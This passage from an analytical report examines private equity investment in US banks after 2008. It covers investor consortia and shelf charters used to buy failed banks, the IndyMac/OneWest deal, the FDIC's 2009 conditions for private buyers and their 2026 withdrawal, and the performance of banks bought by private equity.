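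The private total is a minimum because the Treasury bought its shares mostly from holding companies, which did not have to pass the money on to their banks. Coates and Scharfstein found that the four largest had passed down less than $15 billion of their first $90 billion by the end of 2008. The less Treasury money reached the banks, the more of the $392 billion must have come from elsewhere:

| Treasury money that reached the banks | Capital from other sources | Private equity deals as a share of it |
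|---|---|---|
| All $245 billion | $147 billion | 21 percent |
| Half | $270 billion | 12 percent |
| None | $392 billion | 8 percent |

Even this range is uncertain, because the two totals measure different things. The $392 billion comes from banks' own reports and includes money from their parent companies. A parent might have borrowed that money or held it for years, so some of it may not have been new capital from outside investors. The total also leaves out money that investors gave a holding company if the holding company didn't pass it on to its bank. And because French and colleagues counted only the years in which a bank received more than it paid out, a bank that took in $100 million one year and returned it the next still adds $100 million to the total.

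Some of the $31 billion may have gone to earlier shareholders rather than to the banks. The count also stops a year before the other total does. It is almost five times the total investment that DeYoung and colleagues found, partly because the two sources define private equity and banks differently. The data firm SNL Financial counted only 23 bank and savings association stocks on major exchanges in which a private equity firm held at least 10 percent in May 2013.

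These totals include only the capital that arrived, so a small share for private equity could mean that the rules kept funds out or that funds saw few banks worth buying. Subramanian lists several obstacles besides the control rules. Banks already carry a lot of debt, which leaves a fund little room to add more. An existing bank can also save money by combining a failed bank's branches with its own, so it can bid more than a fund.

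### Savings associations as a comparison

If the Federal Reserve's rules were the main barrier, private equity should have put more money into savings associations, which had a different regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, until 2011. Coates and Scharfstein described that office's approach as only slightly more relaxed than the Fed's, but they said it made possible the sale of IndyMac, a failed savings association, to a group of private equity investors.

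The early deals fit their view. The first two failed institutions that private equity groups bought from the FDIC in the crisis, IndyMac and BankUnited, were savings associations. But from 2010, at least five national banks with private equity backing bought failed banks, and their investors had to satisfy the Federal Reserve. The stricter rules may therefore have delayed such purchases more than they prevented them, although other regulators had changed their procedures in the meantime.

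The April 2008 deals at Washington Mutual, a savings association, and National City, a bank holding company, offer a closer comparison.

| | Washington Mutual | National City |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About $7 billion | $7 billion |
| From the private equity firms named in reports | $2 billion | $985 million |
| Lead investor's stake | Under 25 percent | 9.9 percent |
| Discount to the market price | 33 percent | 40 percent |

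Private equity supplied about twice as much capital to Washington Mutual as to National City, but other investors made up the difference at National City. This suggests that the stricter rules changed who supplied the capital more than how much National City could raise. National City accepted a deeper discount, possibly because it had fewer investors to choose from. Worse loans, or the jump in Washington Mutual's share price just before its deal, could equally explain the gap. Two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

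### No study isolates the effect of the 2008 statement

In a later abstract, DeYoung and colleagues describe private equity investments in 87 publicly traded banks as "made possible by" the Federal Reserve's looser policy. But they studied how the banks and investors fared, and did not test how many of the deals would have happened anyway. Some probably would have, since funds had bought stakes of just under 10 percent before the change and specialist funds could take control of banks under either policy.

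No study seems to have measured the statement's effect on the supply of capital. A study could compare how private equity investment changed after September 2008 in banks and in savings associations, which the statement did not cover. If investment in banks grew faster, the statement would be a likely cause. Even this test would be difficult, because savings associations held more home loans and suffered different losses, and because the Treasury began offering capital to both kinds of institution only three weeks after the statement.

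Private equity funds invest across the whole economy, so even with no ownership rules they would have put only part of their unspent $400 billion into banks. As a rough calculation, if looser rules had drawn in an extra 5 percent of the $400 billion, banks would have received another $20 billion, and an extra 10 percent would have brought $40 billion. The larger figure is more than the $31 billion of private equity deals that American Banker counted over almost five years, but only about a sixth of what the Treasury provided.

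## Investor consortia and ready-made charters for buying failed banks

After September 2008, a private equity fund could hold almost a quarter of a bank's votes and a board seat without taking on the duties of control. But a failed bank needed new owners for all its shares, so funds that did not want to become bank holding companies bought such banks in groups, known as investor consortia. Each fund took a stake below the control threshold in a new company, which became the bank's regulated owner. Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri (2021), in *Private Equity and Financial Stability*, counted 19 consortia, which used 20 bank charters to buy 62 failed banks between 2009 and 2014.

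### Shelf and inflatable charters

When a US bank fails, the FDIC usually sells its deposits and many of its loans to another bank. Only an insured bank can take over the deposits, so a fund with plenty of money but no bank could not bid for them. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Approves First "Shelf Charter"* (2008) noted that this put such investors at a disadvantage. A fund that waited to apply for a bank license, or charter, until it heard that a bank was for sale would probably have been too late.

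In November 2008 the OCC, which regulates national banks, began to approve investors in advance. Under its new "shelf charter", a group got preliminary approval for a national bank that stayed inactive until the group won a bid for a failed bank. The OCC gave the first approval to Ford Group Bank (OCC, 2008). If the FDIC turned down a group's bid, the group could use the same charter for other bids for up to 18 months. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings associations, had a similar procedure.

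Investors could also buy a small, healthy bank and add a large amount of capital to it, an arrangement known as an inflatable charter. They might need approval for the change of control or for a merger, but the bank already had its license and deposit insurance. State Bank and Trust Company, a small Georgia bank that investors had recapitalized, bought twelve failed banks between 2009 and 2011, six of them on a single day.

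### From approval to opening day

A group with a shelf charter went through these steps:

1. The investors formed a company to own the future bank and agreed how much each would pay in.
2. They chose managers and wrote a business plan. The OCC checked both, along with the amount and source of the capital, before giving preliminary approval.
3. They obtained conditional approval for deposit insurance from the FDIC. According to SGR Law's *Shelf Charter Application Requirements* (2008), they also needed the Federal Reserve's conditional approval for a bank holding company.
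4. The FDIC let them see its list of failing banks. Once they had signed a confidentiality agreement, they could study a bank's loans and other records in an online data room.
5. They submitted a sealed bid, and the OCC reviewed their plan for that particular bank.
6. If the FDIC accepted the bid, the regulators gave final approval, closed the failed bank and transferred its deposits to the new one.

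The FDIC shortened its part of this procedure in November 2008. According to French and colleagues, it skipped field investigations and let groups submit their full business plans up to 60 days after approval. It was stricter about money, and objected to plans that would add capital only as the bank grew. Successful groups had signed commitments from their investors and cash in escrow.

The law requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose liquidating a failed bank would cost the fund $100 million, selling it to an existing bank $85 million, and selling it to a consortium $80 million. The consortium wins. It might have won with a less generous offer, but bidders don't know their rivals' offers or the FDIC's estimate of the cost of liquidation.

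Advance approval removed much of the wait between agreeing on a price and getting a decision. But a group still had to pay lawyers and keep its managers and investors committed without knowing whether it would ever win a bank.

More than a year passed before anyone used an OCC shelf charter. The OCC (2010) announced the first use on January 22, 2010, when Bond Street Bank bought a failed bank in Florida. Bond Street, renamed Premier American, bought another a week later and six more by July 2011.

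### How the members stayed below the control threshold

Most consortia set up a limited liability company, whose members can lose only what they invest. The company became a bank holding company, with the duties that involves, but its members generally did not, as long as each stayed within the Federal Reserve's limits for minority investors.

If every share has a vote and each investor stays below 25 percent, a consortium needs at least five investors, because four with 24.9 percent each can supply only 99.6 percent of the capital. The average consortium had about 3.4 investors with stakes of 5 percent or more. If they all met these conditions, investors with smaller stakes must have supplied at least 15 percent of the capital on average. Johnston-Ross and colleagues estimate that private equity firms accounted for more than 70 percent of the ownership. The other owners included asset managers,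 institutional investors and family offices.

The average consortium bid for 5.2 failed banks and won 3.3, usually within one state. More than half of the consortia included a firm that had invested in distressed companies before. Only about ten private equity firms joined more than one consortium, so the method did not depend on a few repeat buyers.

French and colleagues count slightly fewer deals, with 17 acquiring banks and 60 failed ones, because they include only buyers to which the FDIC's 2009 conditions applied or would have applied. They estimate that investors put about $5.4 billion of new capital into these purchases and acquired $63.4 billion of assets. Johnston-Ross and colleagues find that consortia bought 24 percent of all the failed-bank assets that the FDIC sold to acquirers from 2009 to 2014. But $5.4 billion is only about 1.4 percent of the capital that insured banks received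 from all sources between 2008 and 2013.

### IndyMac and OneWest

IndyMac, a California savings association with about $31 billion in assets, failed on July 11, 2008, after heavy losses on mortgages and construction loans. The FDIC ran it while looking for a buyer and signed a letter of intent with an investor group on December 31. The OTS (2009) announced preliminary clearance for the group two days later. The sale closed on March 19, 2009, and IndyMac's branches reopened as OneWest Bank.

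Steven Mnuchin, the chairman of an investment firm called Dune Capital, led the group. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac Bank sold to IMB Management Holdings*, the other investors included J. Christopher Flowers, a specialist in buying banks, and the hedge fund managers John Paulson and George Soros. The FDIC's *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*, its order approving the new bank on March 5, describes the companies above OneWest:

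| Company | Role | Regulated as a holding company? |
|---|---|---|
| OneWest Bank Group | Owned all of OneWest's shares | Yes |
| IMB HoldCo | Pooled the investors' capital | Yes |
| IMB Management Holdings | Mnuchin's company, which managed IMB HoldCo | Yes |
| Paulson & Co. | Owned 24.974 percent of IMB HoldCo | No |
| J.C. Flowers III | Owned 24.974 percent of IMB HoldCo | No |

No member could own more than 24.99 percent of IMB HoldCo. This cap alone did not free Paulson and Flowers from holding company regulation, because the OTS presumed that an investor had control if it held more than 10 percent and was one of the two largest shareholders. Each firm therefore had to file a rebuttal of control, an agreement that limited both its influence over OneWest's management and its business dealings with the bank. The FDIC would not insure OneWest until both firms had signed the agreements and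 the OTS had accepted them.

Paulson and Flowers also asked the FDIC to confirm that they would not control OneWest under two other laws. As a result, they were not liable for the guarantee, introduced in 1991, of an undercapitalized bank's recovery plan, and their stakes did not expose other banks they invested in to a cross-guarantee charge. The investors together had to provide at least $1.55 billion of capital. If Paulson and Flowers paid in proportion to their stakes, each put in about $387 million and had no duty to add more.

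Under this arrangement, most of the money behind the bank came from investors who did not control it. Mnuchin's company accepted regulation as the controlling owner but could own no more than 24.99 percent of IMB HoldCo. Investors who had not accepted that role owned at least three-quarters.

*IndyMac* (2009), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, quoted Cleary Gottlieb's view that the deal met investors' need for "reasonable liability boundaries and appropriate control levers". The financial terms were also attractive. American Banker's *FDIC Closes Sale of IndyMac to OneWest Bank* reported that OneWest took all $6.4 billion of IndyMac's remaining deposits and about $20.7 billion of its assets, at a discount of $4.7 billion. The FDIC also agreed to share losses on a pool of loans. According to American Banker's *IndyMac Goes Private*, OneWest would bear the first 20 percent of losses, and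 the FDIC would bear 80 percent of the next 10 percent and 95 percent of anything beyond that. The FDIC expected the failure to cost it between $8.5 billion and $9.4 billion. Without the discount and the loss sharing, a consortium might well have declined to bid, even if offered the same ownership structure.

In May 2009 another group of investors used a new savings association charter to buy BankUnited, a failed Florida institution. The group included Blackstone, which a year earlier had refused to promise backup support for Alliance Data's credit card bank. As one investor among several, Blackstone could invest in a bank without making such a promise. FedFin, a firm that analyzes financial policy, called the BankUnited deal "awesomely generous" to the buyers but still doubted that the Federal Reserve would let private equity firms take control of the banks they bought.

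### When investors count as one group

Paulson and Flowers together owned almost half of IMB HoldCo. If regulators had combined their stakes, the pair would have been far above the 25 percent threshold. The structure therefore depended on the FDIC's judgment, stated in its order, that Flowers was independent of Paulson.

Under the Federal Reserve's rules for the Change in Bank Control Act, investors act in concert if they knowingly take part in joint activity, or in parallel action towards a common goal of gaining control, even without an express agreement. The rules presume that investors are acting in concert in some cases, such as when companies are under common control or investors file jointly with the securities regulator. Read literally, the definition could cover almost any consortium, since its members negotiate one price, hire one management team and submit one bid.

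A finding under that Act, however, mainly means that the group must notify a regulator, and no notice is necessary if the Federal Reserve is already reviewing the purchase under the Bank Holding Company Act. A finding of control under the Bank Holding Company Act is the greater danger for a fund. American Banker's *Some Models for M&A by Private-Equity Firms* advised that several investors could together own up to 100 percent of a bank without any of them becoming a holding company, as long as none had control and they did not act in concert over the bank's operations or policies. Members could therefore plan the purchase together, but had to be careful about coordinating afterwards. For instance, an agreement to vote as a bloc for directors could have led regulators to combine their stakes.

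Investors sometimes asked for a ruling in advance, and even a small shareholder could need to make a formal filing about what other people might buy. In a case that the OTS (2008) decided, a group limited to a 9.9 percent stake worried that regulators might count any shares the bank's outside directors bought later as part of that stake. The group filed a "rebuttal of concerted action" to keep the two holdings separate.

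The FDIC also had trouble distinguishing independent investors from those acting together. Its *Final Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (2009), which set conditions for private buyers, exempted investors with 5 percent or less of the votes, but only if there was no evidence of concerted action. A strict test for concerted action would have made consortia impossible, while a lax one would have let a single controlling group split its holding into stakes of 24.9 percent. Regulators kept some discretion, which left funds uncertain.

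### Why regulators resisted silo structures

Members of a consortium give up individual control of the bank to avoid the duties that come with it. In a silo structure, one manager keeps control by buying the bank through a separate fund, using money from some or all of the manager's usual investors. That fund may become a bank holding company, but the manager's other funds generally avoid being regulated as one.

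Suppose a manager has $10 billion in a fund that owns industrial companies and $1 billion in a separate fund that owns a bank. If the bank needs another $1.5 billion, regulators can ask only the bank fund for it, and that fund has already spent its money. The manager could also be tempted to have the bank lend to a struggling company in the larger fund.

Both problems worried the Federal Reserve, according to FedFin. The Fed doubted that legal barriers inside a complicated firm would keep the bank separate from the other businesses, and it wanted a regulated company at the top that could make up the bank's losses. FedFin added a political reason: large banks did not want private equity firms as competitors, and feared that more such deals would lead Congress to restrict the banks' own non-banking businesses.

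The FDIC went further and said in 2009 that it would not approve silos as owners of failed banks. It objected that they artificially separated a firm's banking from its other activities so that the firm itself could avoid regulation. It also doubted that the bank would get enough money and management support, even if the fund that owned it agreed to become a holding company.

Fund managers replied that mutual funds and pension plans also separate ownership from control. That comparison is weak, because a mutual fund's manager does not usually run the banks whose shares the fund holds. They made a better argument when they reported that the OTS and the Federal Reserve had already approved purchases involving silos. If so, the Federal Reserve did not always oppose silos, and the FDIC could have judged each case separately. Law firms also complained that the term "silo" had no agreed definition.

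### Who supports the bank if it gets into trouble

The FDIC's strongest complaint about consortia was that investors with less than 24.9 percent each could supply almost all of a bank's capital and still escape most of the law on bank ownership. Under some structures, they were not subject to the Bank Holding Company Act, the Change in Bank Control Act, the cross-guarantee or the limits on dealings with affiliates. They also did not count as "institution-affiliated parties", people and companies that bank regulators can discipline directly.

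The company the consortium created to own the bank had a duty to support it. But such a company may have no other assets to sell when the bank runs short of capital. It can ask its members for more money, but they don't have to provide it.

Investors objected to the FDIC's proposed duty of support, saying they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a bank they could not control. Many funds' contracts with their own investors also prevented them from putting more money into a company later. Investors suggested other safeguards, such as a promise not to use their rights to block new capital from others, or a reserve that the fund would hold for the bank. The FDIC dropped the proposed duty and relied on a higher capital requirement instead.

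On this view, capital already in the bank takes the place of a promise from its owners to add more. Suppose two banks each have $10 billion of assets. One belongs to a consortium and starts with $1 billion of capital and no promise of more. The other starts with $500 million and has a controlling owner with a duty to support it.

| Loan losses | Capital left in the consortium's bank | Capital left in the other bank before any support |
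|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| $800 million | $200 million | Minus $300 million |
| $1.2 billion | Minus $200 million | Minus $700 million |

If losses reach $800 million, the consortium's bank survives without help, while the other bank depends on an owner that may be unable or unwilling to pay. If losses reach $1.2 billion, the consortium's bank fails unless its investors choose to rescue it, while the other bank survives if its owner is rich enough and honors its duty of support. Capital paid in advance is therefore the more reliable protection against moderate losses. A duty of support is most valuable when losses are very large, but that is also when it is hardest to enforce.

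OneWest's history supports part of the investors' reply. Regulators found deficient practices in its mortgage servicing and foreclosures, and in April 2011 the OTS issued an order against IMB HoldCo. The Federal Reserve (2014) replaced it with a similar order after IMB HoldCo became a bank holding company. Regulators thus had a company they could hold responsible for the bank's conduct. This does not show that such a company could raise money for a failing bank, and the consortia were never fully tested on that because none of the 17 acquiring banks had failed by the end of 2020.

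### New York Community Bancorp and later changes

New York Community Bancorp, a bank holding company in trouble over its property loans, used part of the consortium method in March 2024. It raised about $1 billion from a group of investors led by Liberty Strategic Capital, a private equity firm that Mnuchin had founded after serving as Treasury secretary. Joseph Otting, a former head of OneWest, became chief executive.

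But the bank was still open, and the investors bought common and convertible preferred shares in an existing holding company, so they did not need a shelf charter or a winning bid in an FDIC auction. They also had no loss-sharing agreement to protect them from losses on the bank's old loans. In these respects the deal was closer to the 2008 investments in Washington Mutual and National City than to the purchase of IndyMac.

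Regulators have since tried to bring investor groups back to failed-bank auctions. In March 2026 the FDIC approved withdrawing its 2009 conditions, including the ban on silos. Its notice, *Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*, cited the speed of three large bank failures in 2023 as a reason to prepare buyers in advance. Investors must still obey the laws on control, so a manager with a silo would have to satisfy the Federal Reserve.

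The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, also wants faster charters. ABA Banking Journal (2026) and Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) both reported that the FDIC and other agencies were considering an emergency exception that would let a nonbank quickly set up a shelf charter to bid for a failed bank. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported that by June, Hill expected to open advance qualification to more nonbanks later in the year.

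On November 27, 2026, regulators closed United Fidelity Bank, which had nearly $6 billion in assets. McGreevy (2026), in *Feds shut down $6B bank in largest financial shuttering in 3 years*, reports an estimated cost to the FDIC of $1.83 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Regulators Close United Fidelity Bank; FDIC Estimates $1.83 Billion Cost* (2026) reports that an existing bank, First Citizens, bought it. This one sale is little evidence about the new policy.

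## The FDIC's 2009 conditions for private buyers of failed banks

In the summer of 2009 the FDIC drew up a different kind of owner vetting for investor groups that wanted to buy failed banks. Members of these groups avoided the duties that come with controlling a bank by keeping their stakes below the threshold for control, so the FDIC attached its conditions to the purchase instead. Investors had to accept the conditions to bid, and the conditions could apply to an investor with as little as 6 percent of the votes.

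The FDIC badly needed bidders. By the time its board adopted the conditions on August 26, it had closed 81 banks that year and its insurance fund had shrunk to $13 billion, according to The Basis Point's *FDIC Votes 4-1 To Relax Private Equity Rules For Investing In Banks*. When it sold BankUnited that May, the bidders were two private equity groups and TD Bank. One of the private equity groups won, and Subramanian estimates that TD Bank's offer was $1 billion worse. If strict conditions drove such bidders away, the insurance fund would lose more money on failed banks.

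### From the July proposal to the August statement

The FDIC published its *Proposed Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* for comment in July 2009. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, said the agency was "opening high" on capital, and the final version was milder.

| | July proposal | August statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for the first three years | Tier 1 capital of 15 percent of assets | Common equity of 10 percent of assets |
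| Capital after that | "Well capitalized" | "Well capitalized" |
| Source of strength | A commitment through the bank's holding company | No new commitment |
| Pledge of shares to cover another bank's failure | Investors who together hold a majority of two or more banks | Investors who together own 80 percent or more of two or more banks |
| New loans from the bank to its investors | Banned, along with loans to any company they had invested in | Banned, along with loans to companies in which they had held 10 percent for at least 30 days |
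| Minimum holding period | Three years | Three years, with exceptions |

Tier 1 capital is a bank's core capital, which can include some preferred shares. The August measure counted only common equity, but this made little difference to consortia because they had generally used common shares, so the capital required of them did fall by a third.

Investors gained less from the end of the proposed source-of-strength duty. The July proposal required the holding company to agree to sell shares or borrow, though Subramanian read it as putting unlimited liability on minority investors. *Summary of Recommendations Made at the August 5, 2009, Meeting* (Best, 2009) records that private equity representatives welcomed the FDIC's clarification that the duty did not apply to their firms' shareholders. The holding company's existing duties to the Federal Reserve stayed in place. Investors mainly gained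 certainty, since one commenter had feared that other regulators would treat a minority investor's promise of support as a sign of control and subject the investor to the regulation it was trying to avoid.

The pledge resembled the statutory cross-guarantee but also covered investors who controlled neither bank. Suppose five funds each own 20 percent of one bank, and three of them also each own 20 percent of a second. Those three together hold 60 percent of each bank. The July proposal would have required them to pledge their shares in each bank to cover the FDIC's losses on the other, but the August statement would not.

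Seven firms, including Blackstone, TPG and Corsair, argued to the FDIC as the Private Equity Commenters (2009) that a majority overlap in ownership could easily arise by chance. The institutional investors that owned shares in all three of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and PNC together held a majority of each, although nobody thought the banks were commonly controlled. The firms suggested an 80 percent threshold, which the FDIC adopted. The pledge probably mattered little after that, because the 19 consortia that bought failed banks used only 20 charters in total.

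### What the capital rule cost

An ordinary bank counted as well capitalized with Tier 1 capital of 5 percent of its assets, and the FDIC usually asked new banks for 8 percent. For a bank with $1 billion in assets and a yearly profit of $10 million, the different standards work out as follows:

| Required capital | Amount | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (well-capitalized bank) | $50 million | 20 percent |
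| 8 percent (ordinary new bank) | $80 million | 12.5 percent |
| 10 percent (August statement) | $100 million | 10 percent |
| 15 percent (July proposal) | $150 million | 6.7 percent |

The table slightly overstates the loss, because a bank with more capital needs fewer deposits and pays less interest. If deposits cost 2 percent a year, the bank with $150 million of capital would pay $1 million less in interest than the one with $100 million, and its return would be 7.3 percent before tax. Its shares would also be safer, so investors should accept a somewhat lower return.

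Bidders could pass the cost on to the FDIC by offering less. Suppose investors want a 15 percent annual return and capital above 8 percent earns them only 2 percent, by replacing deposits. The August rule ties up an extra $20 million, which costs them $2.6 million a year, or about $8 million over three years. The July rule would have tied up an extra $70 million and cost them about $27 million over the same period.

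The FDIC accepts a bid that is $8 million lower and gets another $20 million of protection if the bank fails again. On these assumptions, the FDIC breaks even only if the bank has roughly a 40 percent chance of failing within three years with losses big enough to use up the extra capital. If investors want a return of only 7 percent, that threshold drops to 15 percent. The real threshold is lower in both cases, because extra capital also prevents some failures and gives the owners more to lose from reckless lending.

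The seven firms estimated a much higher cost. In their example, a bidder for $10 billion of assets would have to cut its offer by $1.8 billion if the capital requirement rose from 8 to 15 percent. That is hard to believe, because the extra capital would be only $700 million and the investors would still own it. At the same 15 and 2 percent rates as before, holding it in the bank would cost them about $270 million over three years, or $730 million over the eight years that the firms assumed. The firms may also have expected the rule to slow the bank's growth, but they did not list all their assumptions.

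Under the rule, regulators would also treat a bank as undercapitalized if its capital fell below the required level. The law firm Paul Hastings (2009) objected that under the July proposal this would happen to a bank with capital of 14.9 percent. After August it could happen at 9.9 percent, almost twice what a competitor needed to count as well capitalized. An undercapitalized bank must have a recovery plan guaranteed by the company that controls it, so a consortium's holding company could face that liability much sooner than other owners, though the consortium's individual members still owed nothing.

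### Loans, resale and hidden owners

The ban on loans to investors went further than the ordinary law on affiliates, which allows some loans and generally does not cover minority investors. The FDIC argued that members of a consortium, unlike bank holding companies, could own industrial companies and might be tempted to have the bank lend to those companies. If a fund owned 15 percent of the bank and 12 percent of a supermarket chain, the bank could not make new loans to the chain. Large private equity groups complained that they would have to watch hundreds of companies, including some they did not control.

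Investors could not sell their shares for three years without the FDIC's approval. Mutual funds were exempt, and the FDIC promised not to unreasonably withhold approval for transfers to affiliates that accepted the same conditions. Bair wanted owners who were "interested in running banks". The firms asked for 18 months, the period in BankUnited's loss-sharing agreement. Most funds would probably have kept their shares for three years anyway. The median private equity investment lasts about six years, and only 12 percent last less than two, according to research Subramanian cites. The rule still had some cost, since a fund could not sell early if it got a good offer or needed cash.

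Other conditions were meant to reveal who owned the bank. Investors had to tell the FDIC about their funds, managers and business model, and about every entity in the chain of ownership. The FDIC would not approve complex structures that hid who owned the bank or made its decisions, including silo structures. It also turned away investors who used entities in secrecy jurisdictions, countries whose laws keep US regulators from getting the information they need. It made an exception for subsidiaries of companies under comprehensive supervision recognized by the Federal Reserve, but few funds could meet that test. Funds often used offshore entities for tax reasons, so in April 2010 the FDIC let offshore investors take part through a wholly owned US subsidiary that kept their records and investor list in the United States.

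The FDIC barred investors from bidding for a failed bank if they had owned 10 percent or more of it. Otherwise a large shareholder might let its bank fail and buy it back with the FDIC sharing the losses.

Subramanian, whom a private equity firm had paid to assess the proposal, thought the limits on affiliates and the disclosure rules were "relatively mild" and unlikely to deter much capital. He objected strongly to the capital ratio, the source-of-strength duty and the cross-guarantee. His view of the milder rules is somewhat credible because it did not obviously serve his client's interests. The FDIC's estimate of the paperwork, a combined 840 hours a year for about 20 investors, also supports it.

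### Exemptions and the anchor group

The FDIC exempted independent investors with 5 percent or less of the votes from its conditions, as well as investors who joined an established bank holding company that kept a strong majority of the new bank. Under the second exemption, the private investors could hold no more than a third of the equity and votes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026). Harold Reichwald, a banking lawyer, told Private Funds CFO that he doubted private equity firms would want to be junior partners (*FDIC establishes rules for private equity bank buyouts*). A bank that had kept one of the top two examination ratings for seven years could apply for release from the conditions, and the FDIC's board could waive any of them if doing so served the insurance fund.

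Under the 5 percent exemption, twenty-five investors with 4 percent each could buy a whole bank without accepting the conditions. The FDIC published answers to investors' questions in December 2009 but quickly withdrew them, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Issues Revised FAQs Regarding Its Private Equity Policy Statement*. In January 2010 it announced that it would presume exempt investors were acting together if they held more than two-thirds of the votes between them, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC and Private Capital* (2010).

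In April the FDIC turned this into a rule, which WilmerHale's *FDIC Releases Additional Questions and Answers Regarding Final Policy Statement* (2010) explains. An "anchor group" of investors holding at least a third of the bank had to accept the conditions, and small investors could volunteer to join so that the group reached that share. In the example, nine of the 25 investors would have to join, because eight would hold only 32 percent. The other 16 could sell their shares whenever they liked, although the bank would still need 10 percent capital. The group had to hold one-third only on the day of the purchase, but most of its members then had to keep their shares for three years.

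An investor with 5 percent or less lost the exemption if it had the right to name a director. Under the April answers on inflatable charters, the conditions also applied to new investors in a small bank if, within 18 months, the bank bought failed banks with more total assets than its own. A bank with $500 million in assets could buy failed banks with a total of $400 million without triggering this test, but not $600 million.

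These changes were themselves a burden on investors. Mondaq's *Another Set of FAQs Regarding Private Equity Investments* called the requirements a "moving target". A group that had agreed on its shareholdings in December might have had to rearrange them in January and again in April.

### Whether private buyers should face stricter terms

The FDIC received 61 individual comment letters, mostly from private capital firms or their representatives, and 3,190 form letters in favor of the proposal. Supporters thought private equity firms took large risks for quick profits, and some wanted to keep them out of banking altogether.

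The FDIC argued for more capital on the grounds that banks less than seven years old made up a disproportionate share of the failures in 2008 and 2009, especially banks that had changed their business plans early and controlled their risks poorly. This supports higher capital for new banks in general, but it is weaker support for a three-year rule, because most of these failures happened between the banks' fourth and seventh years, when a consortium's bank could already have reduced its capital to the ordinary level.

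Opponents wanted private buyers to get the same terms as existing banks. Subramanian argued that the capital requirement should depend on the risk of the failed bank, whoever bought it. The seven firms pointed out that existing banks could be weak buyers. Of the 70 banks that had bought failed ones since the start of 2008, 42 had nonperforming assets, such as bad loans, worth more than 10 percent of their common equity and reserves, and at 13 the share exceeded 25 percent. A consortium's new bank had no earlier loans of its own, and the FDIC usually shared the losses on those it took over. This was their best argument, though it could equally justify requiring more capital from weak existing banks.

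The FDIC's board approved the final statement by four votes to one. John Bowman, the acting head of the Office of Thrift Supervision, voted against it. He argued that all bidders should be treated equally and that the rules were too imprecise, and he complained that he had not seen the full text until just before the meeting. According to the law firm Pillsbury, both he and John Dugan, the head of the OCC, had opposed the July version but voted to publish it. Dugan voted for the final statement, which was milder.

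Private equity firms remained interested in buying failed banks. In American Banker's *After FDIC Rule, PE Wary but Set to Seek Deals*, the investor Wilbur Ross, whose firm had joined the purchase of BankUnited, said he would keep bidding unless the 10 percent capital requirement proved too great a handicap. Thomas Vartanian, a lawyer, expected private equity to do best in auctions that attracted no banks, since all the bidders would then face the same capital rule. Reichwald thought the IndyMac and BankUnited sales might not have happened under the new conditions. The capital rule, at least, would hardly have mattered at IndyMac, whose successor, OneWest, had common equity of 9.8 percent of assets in March 2009, by the seven firms' figures and on a slightly different measure from the rule's.

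Consortia bought dozens of failed banks under these conditions, so the 10 percent capital requirement was not prohibitive. But nobody knows how many groups decided not to bid, or how much the conditions lowered the bids of those that did.

### The end of the conditions in 2026

The conditions stayed in force for more than 16 years. The FDIC's board voted unanimously on March 19, 2026, to withdraw them, effective March 23, according to Orrick's *FDIC rescinds 2009 policy on failed bank acquisitions* (2026). The conditions had restricted nonbank buyers without banning them, although American Banker's *FDIC opens failed bank auctions to private equity firms* described the withdrawal as lifting a ban.

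The FDIC now accepts much of what the commenters told it in 2009. In an internal memo to the board, *Rescission of Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*, Billingsley (2026) called the conditions "onerous and highly prescriptive" and objected that the capital standard applied to no other buyers of failed banks. The FDIC added that its 2009 policy statement had created another point of approval and more uncertainty. Nonbanks took part in the auctions after three large banks failed in 2023. The FDIC thought the conditions might still have limited their bids and kept others away, but it did not estimate the effect.

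Before the change, in October 2025, Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, argued that leaving a failed bank's assets without a buyer was riskier than letting nonbanks own them, according to *FDIC Just Opened Failed Bank Auctions to Private Equity*, a post on the blog of the software company Visbanking. In March he similarly told the board that finding no buyer, or only an expensive one, could be worse than the risk that some bidders would later run into trouble.

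His argument is strongest for very large banks. At a bank with $100 billion in assets, the 2009 rule would have required $10 billion of common equity, almost twice what consortia invested in all the failed banks they bought after 2008. An ordinary well-capitalized bank of that size would need about $5 billion, which is still a lot for a group of funds to raise over a weekend.

Private buyers must still follow the general laws on capital, control, dealings with affiliates and money laundering, so the limits on a controlling owner's other business remain in place.

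## How banks bought by private equity performed

The FDIC set its 2009 conditions because it feared that private owners would take large risks with the failed banks they bought, or sell them quickly. The banks mostly did well. Johnston-Ross and colleagues (Journal of Finance, 2025) found that failed banks kept more branches and attracted more deposits under private equity than under other banks. But regulators had approved every one of these buyers, so their record cannot show how unvetted owners would have behaved.

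### Weaker banks in weaker areas

From 2009 to 2014, private equity consortia bought 62 of the 456 failed banks that found a buyer. On average, according to Johnston-Ross and colleagues, these banks were larger and in worse condition than the ones that existing banks bought:

| | Bought by private equity | Bought by existing banks |
|---|---|---|
| Median assets | $341 million | $193 million |
| Core capital, as a share of assets | 0.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
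| Net interest margin | 2.0 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Construction loans, as a share of all loans | 23 percent | 18 percent |
| Repossessed property, as a share of assets | 6.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Failed banks in the same state | 53 | 35 |
| Sales with FDIC loss sharing | 84 percent | 63 percent |

Consortia also bid more often on banks with little capital, including in auctions they lost, so they seem to have sought such banks out.

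Private equity supplied money for failed banks in places where the usual buyers had least to spend. The natural buyer is a healthy bank nearby, which knows the local borrowers and can combine branches. Private equity was more likely to buy where the neighboring banks also had little capital and many bad loans, or where few of them were much larger than the failed bank.

This pattern makes a simple comparison misleading. A bank in worse condition might do badly under any owner, or improve faster because it had further to recover.

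### Comparing narrow wins and losses

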